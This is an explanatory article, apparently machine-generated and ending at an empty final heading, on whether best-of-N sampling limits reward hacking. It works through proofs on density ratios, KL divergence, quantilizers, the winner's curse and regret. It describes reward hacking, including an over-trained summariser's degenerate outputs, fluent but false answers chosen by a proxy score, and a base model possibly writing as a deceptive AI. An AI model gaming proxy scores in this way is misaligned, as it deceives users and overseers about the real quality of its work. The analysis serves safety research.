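# Does best-of-N sampling limit reward hacking by staying within what the base model already produces?

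## Best-of-N sampling and the safety argument made for it

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Some AI safety researchers consider this safer than reinforcement learning, the main alternative, because best-of-N only picks among answers the model would have given anyway. Whether that reasoning holds depends on how language models produce text and on where the scores come from.

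### How the method works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Huang, Block and colleagues set out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025):

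$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and y is an answer made of T tokens. The formula assigns a probability to every possible string, sensible or not. The model that best-of-N samples from is called the base model, or reference policy.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers often build one by taking a language model, removing the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and putting in a layer that produces a score. They then train it on comparisons: people look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual statistical model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

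$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$* (2026) notes that for mathematics and programming, the reward model may measure correctness instead of human preference. In either case, its output is a proxy score, which stands in for the true score, the quality that people actually want.

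Best-of-N puts the two models together. It draws N independent answers from the base model, scores each one and returns the top scorer. Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue and N is 4, with these invented answers and scores:

| Draw | Answer | Proxy score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Because of the way light works." | 0.3 | Too vague to tell |
| 2 | One sentence: air scatters blue light more strongly than red | 1.2 | Yes |
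| 3 | Three fluent paragraphs: the sky reflects the colour of the sea | 2.2 | No |
| 4 | "I don't know." | −0.9 | No answer |

Best-of-4 returns the third answer, which is false. It scores one point higher than the second answer, which corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person would prefer it. A person in a hurry might indeed prefer it. This answer is a reward hack because it has a high proxy score and a low true score. The term applies regardless of the model's intent, and in this example the base model didn't need to be optimizing for the score to produce the answer.

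If the procedure had stopped after two draws, it would have returned the correct answer. Two more draws raised the proxy score but lowered the true score. Researchers call this over-optimisation when it happens on average over many prompts, so that further selection or training still raises the proxy score but makes the answers worse.

Real reward models can also have the bias toward long answers described in the example. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edit made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but their larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

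Reinforcement learning uses the same scores to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its token probabilities, over many rounds so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-N does not change the weights. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score during reinforcement learning. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers from differing too much from those the reward model saw in training. The second reason is also the core of the safety argument for best-of-N.

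### History and current use

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used best-of-N mainly to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic metric based on word overlap. They optimised hard against each by drawing up to 2,048 summaries, then asked people to judge the results. ROUGE did markedly worse. They called the technique inefficient but liked that it is simple and uses only the ranking of the scores. A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues made it the main method in *WebGPT* (2021). They fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions with the help of a web browser, then kept the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time.

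Best-of-N sampling is now routine. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) describe it as widely used but find it open to reward hacking. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and 82.0% with more computation. For the higher score, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. OpenAI's coding agent had an option for best-of-N runs with up to four attempts at a task, according to its 2026 documentation, *Codex CLI features*.

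Developers also use best-of-N to produce training data. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for physical-world agents. Its developers drew four attempts per question, filtered them for correctness and other qualities, and trained a fresh model on the roughly one million examples that remained. Small values of N are common because each extra draw takes about as much computation as the last but improves the expected score by less.

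The term "base model" can also be misleading in these cases. It usually means a model trained only to predict internet text, but these models had all been trained further. Stiennon and colleagues sampled from a model fine-tuned on summaries. Nakano and colleagues mostly sampled from a model trained to imitate human demonstrations, and sometimes from one trained with reinforcement learning. The four attempts per question in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* also came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had gone through extensive safety training before it was sampled in parallel. If earlier training has already made a reward hack common in the model's outputs, the hack is part of what the base model "already does", and best-of-N selects from a pool that contains it.

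### The argument in steps

The case for best-of-N as the safer method goes like this:

1. Every answer that best-of-N returns is one that the base model wrote.
2. Reward models score such answers accurately, because developers trained them on similar answers.
3. Reinforcement learning moves a model towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable.
4. Best-of-N is therefore less exposed to reward hacking than reinforcement learning.

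Step 1 is true by construction. The rest is empirical, and an early version of it appears in *WebGPT*. People preferred best-of-64 answers to the fine-tuned model's single answers 68% of the time, but preferred the reinforcement-learned model's answers over the same baseline only 58% of the time, although both methods used the same reward model. Nakano and colleagues suggested four possible explanations, which their comparison can't separate. The reward model might be harder to over-optimise by selection than by reinforcement learning, since most of its training data came from the fine-tuned model and from best-of-N. The gap might also arise because 64 attempts use more computation, because choosing afterwards lets the system visit many websites and judge them with hindsight, or because reinforcement learning needs careful tuning while selection needs none.

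Reinforcement learning can produce strange outputs. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-trained a summarising model against an early reward model. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The same misspellings and stock phrases appeared in its summaries of posts about landlords, fridges and girlfriends. Across the models they trained this way, human preference for the summaries first rose and then fell with more optimisation, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement.

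Another result in the same paper fits the argument much less well. When Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning at equal average proxy score, they found that the reinforcement-learned model had moved farther from the starting model, as step 3 would suggest. But people judged the two sets of summaries to be of similar quality, so greater distance did not mean worse answers in that range.

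Step 3 also depends on how developers collect their data. They can gather new comparisons on answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning, then retrain the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues did this with their later reward models, whose data included summaries from models trained with reinforcement learning and from best-of-N with N as high as 512. Such retraining narrows the gap between the two methods, though the next round of reinforcement learning can widen it again.

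I think that's enough on reinforcement learning's side of the ledger; the accuracy claimed in step 2 deserves at least as much suspicion.

"Accurate" there means accurate on average. Huang and colleagues, for instance, measure a reward model's error as the mean squared difference between proxy and true score over the base model's own answers. But best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score, which may have scored highest because it is good or because the reward model badly overrates it.

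Rare answers are easy to miss in such an average. Nakano and colleagues trained their reward models on about 16,000 comparisons, which contain at most 32,000 answers. A type of answer that the base model gives once in 100,000 tries would probably be missing from a set that size. Best-of-64 on 10,000 questions draws 640,000 answers, and about six of them would be of that type. The base model can therefore produce answers very unlike those the reward model was trained on. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the intuition that reward hacking comes from such answers, and reports that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N on grade-school mathematics problems rises and then falls as N grows.

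### Why "within the support" excludes almost nothing

People often make the stronger claim that best-of-N cannot leave the support of the base model, which is the set of answers to which the model gives a probability above zero. This is true but rules out almost nothing, because the support contains every string that fits within the length limit. A language model computes each token's probability by taking the exponential of its raw score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability at every step, and the product of those probabilities, which is the probability of the whole string, is also positive. The gymnastics summary was therefore in the support of the original summarising model before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also leaves the support unchanged, so the literal claim does not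 distinguish the two methods.

Truncated sampling is the exception. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.95. Both set the probability of every other token to zero, so a string that needs a discarded token can never appear. Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens more likely but rules none out unless the temperature is zero, and Nakano and colleagues used 0.8. Truncation would probably block the misspelt gymnastics summary, but it would do little against the three fluent paragraphs about the sea, which contain only ordinary words in a likely order.

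Without truncation, the argument has to be about how improbable an answer selection can reach. The useful measure is the probability of a kind of answer, such as all programs that recognise a test and print the expected output, because even an ordinary single answer is extremely improbable. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. If a kind of answer has probability p, the chance that N draws include at least one answer of that kind is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a kind that the base model produces once in a billion answers, 64 draws include one about once in 16 million attempts.

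Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit. The over-trained summarising model had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, so its typical summary had become something like 10¹⁰⁸ times as probable as before. This ratio of new to old probability is called the density ratio, and best-of-N can raise it to N at most. Alignment researchers were already disputing how much safety this difference provides in a 2022 forum debate. It provides little protection against common hacks. A hack that the base model produces once in fifty answers will appear at least once among 64 draws 73% of the time, and best-of-N will return it whenever the reward model scores it highest.

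## Proofs of how far selection can shift a model's outputs

A short proof shows that the density ratio is at most N. For any set of answers, let p be the probability that one draw from the base model is in that set.

1. Best-of-N returns one of its own draws, so it can return a member of the set only if at least one of the N draws is a member.
2. As before, N independent draws include at least one member with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.
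3. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Here that sum is Np.

Therefore

$$P(\text{best-of-}N \text{ returns a member}) \le 1-(1-p)^N \le Np$$

Dividing by p shows that selection multiplies the probability of the set by at most N. The same limit applies to a single answer, which is a set with one member. The proof requires no assumptions about the reward model, so it holds even if an attacker chose the scores.

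The first inequality becomes an equality when the reward model scores every answer in the set above every answer outside it. The table below assumes this worst case, in which best-of-N selects a hack whenever one is among the samples.

| Probability of the hack per draw | N = 16 | N = 1,000 | N = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 0.1% | 5.8% |
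| e⁻³⁰ (about 1 in 11 trillion) | 1 in 670 billion | 1 in 11 billion | 1 in 180 million |

As long as Np is well below 1, the chance of returning the hack is almost exactly Np. At p = 1 in 1,000 and N = 1,000, the product is 1 but the chance is only 63%, because some batches contain the hack more than once and others don't contain it. Which row applies to a real hack depends on how often real models produce it, which researchers can learn only by sampling and counting. Which column applies depends on the developer's budget. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the limit is fixed only while N is fixed, so a developer who draws more samples gets a weaker limit.

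At its optimum, by contrast, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by e^{βr}, where r is the proxy score and 1/β is the weight on the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, work through a model with one good answer and a group of bad ones. The base model gives a bad answer with probability ε, and the judge that supplies the scores wrongly rates the bad answers γ points above the good one. After training, the share of bad answers is

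$$\frac{\varepsilon e^{\beta\gamma}}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon e^{\beta\gamma}}$$

Suppose ε is one in a million, γ is one point and the penalty weight is 0.05, so that β is 20. Bad answers then make up 99.8% of the trained model's output, while best-of-16 with the same judge returns a bad answer 0.0016% of the time. A heavier penalty weight of 0.2 would have reduced the trained model's share of bad answers to 0.015%, but the developer would have to know about the judge's error to choose it. On ordinary outputs, that error gives the judge a mean squared error of only ε(1 + γ)², or four in a million.

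A limit of N on every answer is still compatible with a large overall change. Rank the base model's answers by proxy score, and let u be the share of draws that score no higher than a given answer. All N draws score no higher than that answer with probability uᴺ. From this, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact output distribution of best-of-N when no two answers tie:

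$$\pi^{(N)}(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Here F(y) is the chance that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. If y is individually improbable, the density ratio is about N u^{N−1}, where u = F(y). Only the highest-scoring answers become nearly N times as likely. With N = 64, answers outside the top 6.4% become less likely than in a single draw, and the top 6.4% make up 98.5% of the output.

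### The KL divergence of best-of-N

Papers on over-optimisation usually report distance from the base model as a KL divergence, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-N the usual formula follows from the density ratio. If every single answer is very improbable, u varies almost continuously between 0 and 1, and the KL divergence is the average of log(N u^{N−1}) over the answers that selection returns:

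$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\left[\log N + (N-1)\log u\right]du$$

The log N term is a constant and averages to itself. For the other term, integration by parts shows that the average of log u is −1/N. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, 3.2 for N = 64 and 10 for N = 60,000. The growth is so slow that matching the 250 nats of the over-trained summarising model would take about 10¹⁰⁹ draws. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes this slow growth as the method's main limitation. On tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true score began to fall, which is why the table includes N = 60,000. But nats are hard to compare across methods. OpenAI also found that best-of-N was more efficient per nat than reinforcement learning when the KL divergence was small.

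Several papers, including the one by Stiennon and colleagues, treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the base model gives each of two answers with probability one half, and the reward model prefers answer 1. Best-of-N returns answer 0 only if all N draws are answer 0, which happens with probability 2⁻ᴺ. As N grows, the probability of answer 1 approaches one, which is only double its starting value, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.8 nats at N = 16 and grows without limit as N increases.

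The formula overestimates the KL divergence here because the draws repeat. An answer with a substantial probability occupies a range of values of u, and its actual density ratio is the average of N u^{N−1} over that range. Averaging these ratios can only lower the KL divergence. The formula overshoots by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely answer. With N = 64 and δ at one in a million, that is 0.008 nats, so the formula is nearly exact for long answers. It is less accurate for questions like "What is the capital of France?", where one answer is very likely. Beirami and colleagues tried that prompt on Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, and found that the formula was already a loose upper bound at about 20 draws.

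Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same bound differently. He represents the scores as a function of exponential random variables, computes the KL divergence between the largest of N such variables and a single one, and gets log N − (N − 1)/N. Applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the KL divergence between their distributions, so the bound also holds for the scores, and from there for the answers. His proof also covers infinite sets of answers and, under a mild condition, reward models that give several answers the same score.

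### Why a limit on every answer is stronger than a limit on the average

A KL divergence is an average, and an average can stay small while a few answers move enormously. Consider the hack in the bottom row of the table, with probability e⁻³⁰. Suppose a trained model gives that hack on one prompt in three and otherwise behaves exactly like the base model. Its KL divergence is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\log\frac{1/3}{e^{-30}} + \tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 9.4 \text{ nats}$$

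Best-of-60,000 has a slightly larger KL divergence, about 10 nats, but returns the hack at most once in 180 million prompts. The hacking model is therefore closer to the base model when measured by KL divergence alone.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* proves a more extreme result for reward models with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that very large errors are rare but not nearly as rare as under a bell curve. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score while its average true score stays about where the base model's was, by very occasionally giving an answer that the reward model hugely overrates. That answer adds to the KL divergence roughly its new frequency times the logarithm of the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, and with heavy tails the error grows faster than this logarithm. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the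 paper finds that the optimal model under a KL penalty does improve its average true score.

Mroueh also relates the average to the limit on every answer by bounding a family of measures called Rényi divergences, in which a parameter α sets how heavily the largest density ratios count. At α = 1 the measure is the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, the measure becomes the strictest in the family because only the largest ratio counts, and the bound for best-of-N rises to log N, the logarithm of the limit proved at the start.

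### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor studied this kind of limit in 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. She wanted an alternative to agents that pick the highest-scoring action, such as a trading agent that crashes the stock market to make money because its instructions don't forbid it. Her proposal, the quantilizer, ranks the actions of a trusted base distribution by proxy score and samples actions from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, samples from the top 10%. When the base is a language model, the actions are its answers.

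Now let every answer have a cost that the proxy score ignores. The cost can be anything, as long as it is never negative. Taylor's first theorem is that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base model's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

The proof is that restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies any answer's probability, and therefore its contribution to the expected cost, by at most 1/q. MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper*, gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 100 times that of its base distribution.

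Her second theorem is that no rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score. Suppose a rule's expected cost never exceeds 1/q times the base model's, whatever the cost may be. This must hold when one answer has a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0, so the rule can choose that answer with at most 1/q times its base probability. The same limit applies to every answer. The highest expected proxy score under this limit comes from assigning the top-scoring answer its maximum probability, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. They do so after the top fraction q, which makes the resulting rule the quantilizer.

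Best-of-N has the same guarantee with N in place of 1/q, and the proof is even simpler. If costs are never negative, the cost of the returned answer is at most the total cost of all N draws, and the expected total is N times the base model's expected cost. If a hack has cost 1 and every other answer has cost 0, the guarantee reduces to the bound Np.

However, a 0.1-quantilizer always returns an answer from the top tenth of the base model's answers, while best-of-10 returns one from outside it 35% of the time. On average, the quantilizer's answer outranks 95% of the base model's answers and best-of-10's outranks 91%, as the second theorem would suggest. But at the same KL divergence from the base model, best-of-10's answer ranks higher on average. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of only 1.4 nats, compared with 2.3 for the 0.1-quantilizer. A quantilizer limited to 1.4 nats would have to draw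 from the top quarter, and its average answer would outrank only 88%.

A participant in the forum discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-N simpler than a quantilizer and "almost as good". One way to build an actual quantilizer is to keep drawing answers until one scores above the threshold for the top fraction q, which takes 1/q draws on average. Beirami and colleagues analyse this procedure under the name rewind-and-repeat, and Sriraman and Block study a related quantile rule.

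Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks. In one, a pinball game, the proxy was the game's own score, and the true score subtracted a penalty for keeping the ball trapped between two bumpers. On all three tasks, the quantilizers had better true scores than agents trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, one quantilizer, with q = 0.01, did clearly better on a hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in pinball and on a task with a car between two hills. The theorem's conditions held only in pinball. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the top-scoring games, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem. Best-of-N avoids this source of error because it samples from the base model directly.

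### Objections to the guarantee

Multiplying the base model's expected cost by N gives a reassuring bound only if that cost is small. Suppose one in a million of a base model's answers would cost a company $10 million. The expected cost is $10 per answer, so the theorem guarantees only that best-of-64 will have an expected cost of at most $640 per answer, which is of little use to the company. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about applying quantilizers to language models, thinks that the serious vulnerabilities come from a training distribution that was unsafe to begin with, and that this matters more than the number of draws.

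Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that training the base model to imitate people who would never do the harmful thing does not avoid the problem. An imitator's training loss rises sharply when it gives too little probability to what people do, but barely rises when it gives some probability to what they never do. Putting 1% on a forbidden action adds only 0.01 nats to the loss. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator should give some probability to such actions, because it can't yet rule much out.

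The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates, each expressed as a program, and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data so far, there is another that makes exactly the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then pursues the proxy score by any means. Both fit the data equally well, so if the second is Δ bits longer, the imitator must give it at least 2^{−Δ} times the weight of the first. For Δ = 20, that is about one in a million, the middle row of the table. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep turning up. Language models are not ideal imitators of this kind, and Cohen and colleagues accept that today's systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as the theorem describes it. But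 when they fine-tuned Mixtral, an open-weight model, by reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours, a result they call bad but not catastrophic.

The theorem also requires that costs are never negative, so an answer can be worse than its proxy score suggests but not better. Carey extends it to answers with hidden benefits, where the guarantee is much weaker. Suppose the base model gains a hidden 10 points on 90% of its answers and loses a hidden 90 on the other 10%. These average to zero, so the proxy score looks perfectly calibrated. If the bad tenth has the highest proxy scores, a 0.1-quantilizer picks only from that tenth and loses 90 points every time. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, the only rule with any guarantee is to sample from the base model without selecting. *When to use quantilization*, a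 forum post with the same analysis, considers unlimited gains and losses the right assumption for a fully general autonomous task, where one action can have enormous effects in either direction.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a different objection, that the guarantee limits usefulness. According to the post, a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more capable, because the danger and the capability both come from moving towards outputs that the base model rarely gives. With enough draws, a model prompted to write as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist may at some point write as a deceptive AI posing as one. The gain in score is also small relative to the added risk. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises the expected top score only from 2.5 to 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the upper limit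 on expected harm rises tenfold.

The tenfold rise applies only to the ceiling, so expected harm itself may rise less or even fall. It reaches the ceiling only if all the harmful answers are at the very top of the proxy ranking. If the reward model scores most harmful answers low, selection makes them rarer. One reply to the post adds that the fair comparison is with an unrestricted optimiser, and that quantilizers suit tasks where the base distribution is safe and light filtering is enough.

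### Many prompts and many steps

The limit of N applies to each prompt separately. If a hack has a one-in-a-million probability under the base model, best-of-16 has at most a 0.0016% chance of selecting it on any one prompt. Over a million prompts, best-of-16 would produce up to 16 such hacks on average, compared with one from the base model alone. Even the e⁻³⁰ hack would be expected five or six times in a billion prompts at N = 60,000. For harms that add up across prompts, the expected total is still at most N times the base model's.

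The factor can be much larger for harms that depend on several choices together. A participant in *Explained simply quantilizers* describes an agent that quantilizes each day of stock trading separately, where correlations between the days can compound into a worse outcome. MIRI's announcement also mentions that Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The same thing happens within a single answer if a system chooses the best of N continuations at each of T steps. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Selection can multiply each of these by up to N, so it can multiply the product by up to Nᵀ. Beirami and colleagues prove a matching result for KL divergence, showing that its bound grows in proportion to the number of blocks of text. They note that the effective N grows exponentially with that number.

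If the e⁻³⁰ hack consists of 50 steps, each with a probability of 55%, best-of-4 on whole answers returns it at most four times in 11 trillion. If the system instead picks the best of four at every step, and the scorer always scores highest the step that leads towards the hack, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole hack appears in 12% of answers. Both methods generate the same amount of text. The increase depends on the hack being spread over many fairly likely steps. If all the improbability lay in a single step, choosing step by step would still raise the hack's probability by a factor of four at most.

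## Proofs of what reward errors still do within that limit

Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is under the base model. The quality of the selected answers depends on the second step of the safety argument, that reward models score the base model's answers accurately. Several proofs show that best-of-N can turn a reward model's small average error into a large one, even though it only returns answers the base model wrote.

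### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains that best-of-N suffers from the winner's curse. When several bidders estimate the worth of the same object, the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated it, so the winner overpays. Similarly, an answer is more likely to win in best-of-N if the reward model's error raises its score. The top scorer therefore tends to be an answer that the reward model overrates, even if none of the candidates is unusual.

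Suppose that the true quality of the base model's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The reward model adds an independent error with the same spread, which averages zero at every level of quality. With 64 draws, the winner's proxy score is on average 3.3 points above the mean, but its true quality is only 1.7 points above. The other 1.7 points (the figures are rounded) are error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for the overstatement:

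$$\text{average overstatement} = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, which is one half in the example. κ_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, which is 2.3 for N = 64.

The winner's curse can occur without over-optimisation. In this example, the selected answer is still much better than a typical one, and it keeps improving as N grows. A perfect reward model would have picked an answer 2.3 points above the mean, so the errors lower the selected answer's quality by 0.7 points and make its score misleading. More selection does harm only if the errors are larger or more concentrated among the top scores.

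A model with good average accuracy can still be badly wrong about the option it ranks highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example about treatment decisions, in which a straight-line model predicts outcomes accurately, is well calibrated and was fitted to randomised data. Choosing the treatment with the highest predicted benefit selects the most extreme one, where there are few data points and the model's errors are largest. The model predicts a large benefit there, but the real benefit is zero.

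### From average error to error after selection

The cap on the density ratio limits how bad this can get. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's answers. A squared error is never negative, so it behaves like the costs in the quantilizer theorem, and selection can multiply its average by at most N. The average size of an error is never more than the square root of the average squared error. Therefore

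$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}\,|\hat r - r^\star| \le \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

where r̂ is the proxy score and r* the true score. Huang and colleagues derive the same bound from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the average error after best-of-64 is at most 0.08. After best-of-10,000 the bound is 1, the whole range of the scale, so it guarantees nothing.

Drawing too few answers has a cost as well, because the batch may contain no good ones. To measure this, Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with some better model π*, and define a coverage coefficient:

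$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]$$

The coverage coefficient C is the better model's probability of giving an answer divided by the base model's, averaged over the better model's answers, so a large C means poor coverage. If the better model always gives one correct proof and the base model writes that proof once in 50 tries, C is 50.

Their main theorem bounds the regret, which is the better model's average true score minus that of best-of-N. If scores run from 0 to 1 and N is large enough compared with C, then up to a constant factor

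$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The left-hand term falls as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the better model's. The right-hand term is the bound on error after selection, and it grows. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, with the constant factors left out, the two terms are:

| N | Missing the good answers | Trusting the reward model | Total |
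|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total is lowest near N = 440. Because N controls both terms, a developer can't draw more answers to find the good ones without also giving the reward model's errors more influence over which answer is chosen. A better reward model therefore improves best-of-N slowly. If ε falls a hundredfold, the regret at the best N falls only about 22-fold, ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't beat this rate in general, whereas the best possible method's regret would fall a hundredfold. The gap closes when no single answer is much more likely under π* than under the base model, for example on tasks where every answer is either right or wrong.

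### A reward model built to fail

An upper bound might be too gloomy, so Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Their simplest construction needs only three answers:

- An ordinary answer has a true score of 0 and a proxy score of 0, and the base model gives it most of the time.
- A correct answer has a true score of 1, has probability 1/C, and is slightly underrated.
- An overrated answer has a proxy score of 1, the highest of the three, and probability 1/(2N). Its true score is 1 − Δ, where Δ is the smaller of 1 and √(Nε²).

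Best-of-N returns the overrated answer whenever it is in the batch, which happens at least 39% of the time. With ε = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the overrated answer is worthless and turns up on average once in 20,000 draws. It adds only 0.00005 to the reward model's mean squared error, half of the 0.0001 that ε allows.

The construction uses a different reward model for each N, so it proves that such reward models exist, not that developers have one. If we keep the last reward model fixed and vary N, best-of-64 returns the worthless answer 0.3% of the time, best-of-10,000 39% of the time and best-of-100,000 99% of the time. The reward model, the base model and the average error are the same in all three cases. I therefore think the premise "the reward model is accurate on the base model's answers" is incomplete unless it includes a number of draws.

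### Counting wins instead of points

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model ranks every answer correctly, best-of-N is optimal for any base model and any N, even if the scores are far off. Multiplying all the scores by ten, for example, changes the squared error but not which answer is chosen. Sriraman and Block therefore replace the squared error with a pairwise error, which measures how often the proxy score and the true score disagree about which of two answers drawn from the base model is better. A tie in only one of the scores counts as half a disagreement.

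They also replace the average true score with the win rate, the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the base model. Selection changes the distribution of only one of the two answers in that comparison, so it can multiply the rate of disagreement by at most N. If ε now stands for the pairwise error, the shortfall in win rate against a better model π* satisfies

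$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim N\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon) + \mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The last term is the share of the better model π*'s output that cannot be matched if no answer may become more than M times as likely as it is under the base model. If π* always gives one answer, and the base model gives that answer once in 50 tries, the term is 0.8 when M is 10 and zero when M is 50 or more.

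Sriraman and Block then prove that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no other method of sampling and scoring has a better worst case than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N isn't close to optimal, but their result concerns the average true score, while Sriraman and Block's concerns the win rate. Moving from an answer that beats 99% of the base model's output to one that beats 99.99% adds less than one percentage point to the win rate, but it might double the true score. Sriraman and Block point out that the earlier lower bounds rely on rare answers of this kind. The two results also use different measures of reward-model error, pairwise and squared. Neither bounds the other in general, and a reward model can have no pairwise error but an enormous squared error.

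Measuring performance by win rate does not eliminate reward hacking. The bound still grows with N and soon becomes uninformative. If the reward model misorders one pair in a hundred (ε = 0.01), Nε reaches 1 at N = 100. Win rate is also a poor measure of safety because it ignores how bad a losing answer is, so a clumsy sentence counts the same as a command that deletes a customer's database. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error gives no guarantee about the average true score, so their optimality result gives little assurance against rare disasters.

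### Heavy and light tails

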